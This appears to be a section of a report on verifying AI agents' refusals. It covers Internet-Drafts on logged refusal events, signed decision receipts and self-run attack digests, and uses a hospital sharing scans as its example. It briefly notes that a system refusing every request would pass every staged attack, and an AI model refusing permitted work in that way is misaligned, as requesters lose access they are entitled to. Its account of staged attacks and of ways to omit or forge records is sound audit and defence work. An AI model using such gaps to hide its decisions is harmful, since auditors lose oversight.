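*Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes logging each request before its outcome is known, to expose selective records. The motivating case is the chatbot Grok, which, in Kamimura's account, generated millions of harmful images in January 2026 while its provider claimed that its moderation was working, a claim outsiders had no way to check.

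The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft. When a request arrives, the system must create an ATTEMPT record before it starts any safety evaluation. The record contains a hash of the prompt, not the prompt itself. The system then adds exactly one outcome that refers to this attempt:

- DENY if it refused the request
- GENERATE if it produced the content
- ERROR if something failed for technical reasons

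An auditor can then check a completeness rule:

attempts = denials + outputs + errors

Each outcome must also belong to one attempt, and no attempt may have two outcomes. Suppose a system receives 1,000 requests, refuses 120, answers 850 and fails on 30. The table shows what the rule detects if somebody tampers with the record.

| Record | Attempts | Denials | Outputs | Errors | Result of the check |
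|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and honest | 1,000 | 120 | 850 | 30 | Passes |
| One denial is missing | 1,000 | 119 | 850 | 30 | Fails, because an attempt has no outcome |
| One attempt has two denials and another has none | 1,000 | 120 | 850 | 30 | Fails, although the totals match |
| One attempt and its output are both missing | 999 | 120 | 849 | 30 | Passes |
| One output appears as a denial | 1,000 | 121 | 849 | 30 | Passes |

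The fourth row shows the most serious gap. A provider that wants to hide a harmful image can remove both the attempt and its output, and the remaining 999 records still balance. Kamimura acknowledges this and says that detecting the removal requires a separate commitment to the whole set of records, such as a transparency log or a batch with a fixed number of events.

The protection therefore depends on when the provider registers its records. The draft requires the provider to create the attempt record before the evaluation, but only recommends registering it. In the draft's basic setup, the provider registers records about once a day, so it has hours to drop an embarrassing pair of records. In the strictest setup, it registers them within seconds. Even then, a request that the provider never logs leaves no trace. In the latest version, from 24 October 2026, Kamimura withdrew an earlier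 claim that logging attempts first "prevents" selective logging, and now claims only that it makes some omissions detectable.

A failed check doesn't prove misconduct. An attempt without an outcome may still be waiting for a human reviewer, so under the draft, operators should document how long outcomes can take.

Nobody outside Kamimura's organisation is known to have implemented the format. The organisation has published a proof of concept, but hasn't assessed it against the draft.

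### What would change for requests between agents

Kamimura's draft covers requests to generate content, so the hospital would have to adapt it. GENERATE would become a permit. The draft's suggested categories of refusal, such as deepfakes and extreme violence, don't fit a refusal based on a retention limit, but operators may define their own. The draft makes the reason for a refusal optional, but the hospital should make it mandatory.

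Some answers between agents also don't fit the three outcomes. If the hospital offers 4,200 scans for 12 months instead of 5,000 for 24, it could log a denial of the original request and then a new attempt when the institute requests the reduced terms. While a decision is pending, the log would contain an attempt without an outcome. A later revocation would need its own type of record, because a second outcome for the same attempt would break the completeness rule.

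The most useful difference is that the requester is an independent witness. The hospital's agent could register the request and send the institute the receipt before evaluating it. If no receipt arrived, the institute would know immediately that the hospital might not have logged the request. The institute could also keep its own signed copy and use it later to show that the hospital's record was incomplete.

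Farley's draft has a field that could help match the two sides' records. It contains a hash of the agent's identity, the type of action, the permissions it needs and the time. Both sides get the same hash for the same action only if they use exactly the same values, including the time.

A witness can confirm only what happened to its own requests. If the hospital secretly gave a competitor 24 months, the competitor would have no reason to report that its request was missing from the log. The institute could prove that the hospital had refused its request, but not that the hospital had treated all requesters alike.

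### Signed receipts for single decisions

Farley's individual draft doesn't require a record of the attempt. A program between an agent and its tools signs a receipt for each policy decision, which is "allow", "deny" or "rate_limit". The receipt can include a reason code and a hash of the policy in force. SCITT also calls its proofs receipts, but the transparency service issues those, not the party that made the decision.

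In the draft's example, an agent tries to delete a database. The receipt lists the reason as `tier_insufficient` and shows both the agent's trust level and the level it would need. The required level works as a remedy field, although the format has no general field for remedies or for an expiry date.

A related type of receipt records who imposed the restriction. The value `policy-block` means an external policy stopped the agent, and `agent-refusal` means the agent declined by itself. This serves part of the same purpose as the `decided_by` field in a refusal message.

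The policy hash is useful if the institute suspects that the hospital changed its limit after the refusal. The hospital can show an auditor its policy, and the auditor can check that the text produces the hash in the receipt. If the receipt was registered when the hospital refused, the hospital can't substitute a later policy.

A signature does not protect against forgery if the verifier takes the public key from the receipt. An attacker could write a false refusal, sign it with a new key and include that key in the receipt. The signature would verify even though the hospital did not issue the refusal. A public test of the draft's previous version revealed this weakness, and Farley now requires verifiers to get the key through a separate trusted channel.

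The set of receipts can also be incomplete. A hash chain shows a gap if a receipt is missing from the middle, but the hospital can hide a decision by not creating a receipt for it.

### Staged attacks that the system should refuse

Real requests may never test some of the hospital's rules. In *Refusal Transparency*, Sabey (2026) proposes that an operator attack its own system and publish the results in a format called a refusal digest, which is another individual Internet-Draft. Sabey developed the format from a system that manages the transfer of authority between agents.

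Each attack runs on a fresh, isolated copy of the system. In one of the draft's examples, somebody tries to push through an illegal amendment. The hospital could stage a request from an invented institute that wants to keep scans for 24 months. The digest would then contain:

- a description of the attack and of the rule that should stop it
- the result, either `refused` or `unexpected_pass`
- the exact error message that the system returned
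- the forbidden events, meaning the entries that a successful attack would have left, such as `TransferCompleted`
- the full signed event log of the attempt

Anyone with the operator's public key can check the digest offline. The verifier confirms that the signatures are valid and that no forbidden event appears in the log of a refused attack, and then recounts the totals. A digest that accurately records a successful attack still passes these checks, so a reader who wants to know whether the system stopped every attack also needs to check that the number of refusals equals the number of attacks.

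An operator could run the tests once and republish the same logs every week. To expose this, the current version puts a seed, a string of 64 characters, in each digest. The identifiers in the test depend on the seed:

identifier = UUIDv5(namespace(seed), label)

The invented institute's identifier is computed from the seed with UUIDv5, a standard function that always turns the same inputs into the same identifier. When the seed changes, so does the identifier. If the hospital put last week's log into a digest with this week's seed, the log would contain the wrong identifier and the check would fail. The attacks and the forbidden events stay the same, so readers always know what the operator tested.

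Sabey also recommends deriving each new seed from the previous digest, which links the runs in a chain. But the operator chooses the first seed, so it could produce a year's worth of digests in one afternoon and publish them one at a time. A transparency log wouldn't reveal this, because a receipt shows only that a digest existed by a certain date. An outsider could prevent this by choosing an unpredictable seed just before each run.

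The main limit is that the operator vouches for its own test. The digest doesn't prove who ran the attacks, or that the hospital uses the tested version of the software with real requesters. An operator that controls all the signing keys could write a suitable log without running any attacks. Sabey acknowledges this reliance on self-attestation and expects later versions to add signatures from independent testers and a link to the exact software.

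The method also relies on the system to record every transfer it makes, because the lack of a recorded forbidden event doesn't prove that none occurred. A system that refused every request would withstand every attack, so the hospital should also stage requests that its agent ought to grant, as SudoBench does with its paired scenarios.

| | Refusal events | Decision receipts | Refusal digests |
|---|---|---|---|
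| What the operator records | Each content request and its outcome | Each policy decision about a tool | A set of staged attacks |
| What an outsider can check | Every registered attempt has one outcome | Who signed the decision, and under which policy | No forbidden event appears in the signed logs |
| What can remain hidden | Requests that the operator never logged | Decisions without a receipt | How the system treats real requests |

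The hospital could combine these methods by logging attempts to show that it answers requests, issuing receipts to document its reasons for refusing, and publishing digests to show that its rules work on cases that rarely arise.

### Recorded, carried out and correct

A registered refusal can support three claims, each of which needs different evidence. The easiest to prove is that the hospital recorded a refusal. The hospital's signature and the receipt from the transparency service are enough.

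Proving that the refusal took effect is harder, because the hospital could register a denial and then send the scans through another channel. An auditor would have to compare the refusal with the archive's transfer records, and preferably with records that the hospital doesn't control. A complaint from the institute that it received nothing would be good evidence, but the auditor couldn't rely on the institute's account if it had secretly received the scans. None of the formats can prove that an unlogged transfer never happened.

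Kamimura accepts that a record establishes only that someone claimed a refusal and when, not whether the refusal was correct. To check the decision, an auditor needs the request, the policy and the facts at the time, such as the accreditation register and the list of consents. If ordinary code applied the policy, the auditor can rerun the code and should get the same answer.

This would show that the refusal followed from the hospital's policy, but not that the policy was fair or legal. A hospital that accepted accreditations only from its own country could follow its policy in every refusal and still discriminate against foreign institutes.

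JustAct and the 2005 audit logic don't fill this gap, because they have agents justify their actions but not their refusals.

### Hashes, guessable requests and retention

A log of refusals can expose the people it is supposed to protect. The record of a refused request for a scan might reveal that someone was a patient, just as a carelessly worded refusal could. Kamimura's draft therefore forbids storing the original prompt, and the log keeps only its hash.

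This works for long, unusual texts, but requests between agents are often short and follow a fixed pattern. Suppose an agent requests one patient's scan, and only the seven-digit patient number is unknown. An ordinary laptop can hash all 10 million possible versions of the request within seconds and find the one that matches the log.

Kamimura suggests restricting access to the log, limiting the number of queries and deleting records after a time. None of these measures helps against someone who already has a copy. An optional part of Farley's format gives better protection by adding a salt, a random value, to each field before hashing it. In simplified form:

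commitment = SHA-256(field name, salt, value)

With a salt of 16 bytes, the minimum in the draft, an attacker would have to try up to 2¹²⁸ salts for each patient number, which is impossible in practice. The hospital can later reveal one field by disclosing its value and salt, with a proof that the signed receipt includes it. For example, it could show an auditor that the ground for refusal was `retention_over_limit` while keeping the patient number hidden.

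Farley's draft forbids raw prompts and tool arguments in receipts, but it also lets a receipt include the first 256 characters of a tool's input as a preview. If the request is short, the preview could contain the patient number, so the hospital should leave it out.

An append-only log also conflicts with the need to delete personal data. The hospital could put only salted hashes in the public log and keep the texts and salts in its own database. Once it deletes a text and its salt, the remaining hash is practically meaningless, but nobody can check the ground for that refusal any more. The hospital therefore has to decide how much time to give a patient or an institute to dispute it. The setups in Kamimura's draft keep records for at least six months, two years or five years.

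Even when a log's contents are well protected, its visible timestamps can reveal how busy the hospital's agent is, and identifiers that stay the same can show which refusals went to the same requester. Deleting the salts doesn't remove this information.

Hashing doesn't necessarily take a record outside the GDPR, since the hospital may still be able to link it to a person. Amendments to the GDPR are under negotiation but are not yet law. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the member states want to keep the current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.

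### Legal duties to keep logs and give reasons

European law, mainly the EU AI Act and the GDPR, requires some operators to keep logs and some to explain their decisions, but no general rule requires an agent to publish its refusals.

| Provision | Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk AI systems must be able to log events automatically | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
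| AI Act, Article 19 | Providers must keep these logs for at least six months | From the same dates |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation | Since 2 August 2026 |
| GDPR, Article 12(4) | An organisation that doesn't act on a person's request about their data must give reasons | Already applies |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They were due to apply from August 2026 for one group of systems and from August 2027 for another. The earlier new date applies to systems in the areas listed in Annex III, which include employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The later date applies to AI in certain regulated products, for instance as a safety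 component. An agent that shares scans with researchers doesn't clearly belong to either group, so the hospital may never have to log its refusals under the Act.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs that help to identify risks and monitor how a system operates. It doesn't mention refusals, signatures or access for outsiders, so an ordinary log under the operator's control could satisfy it. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, and those contents include input data only if it led to a match.

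The six-month minimum also has limits. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, it covers only logs under the provider's control, and other laws, especially on data protection, can set a different period.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets out a person's right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision rests on the output of a high-risk system from Annex III and significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The 2026 regulation postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, but not this article, so the right may have little practical effect until December 2027. The institute could rarely use it anyway, because a refused data request seldom affects anyone's health or rights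 in this way.

The GDPR's duty is more immediate. Under Article 12(4), an organisation that doesn't act on a person's request about their own data must tell them why within one month, and that they can complain to a supervisory authority and go to court. This covers a patient who asks the hospital to delete a scan or provide a copy, but not the institute's own request.

If the patient sends an agent, the hospital can't meet its duty with a refusal code alone. The refusal message would need to give the reasons in a form the patient can understand and list the two routes for a complaint. If the hospital registered a salted hash of that message, it could later prove that it had written the reasons within the month, but not that the patient had received them.
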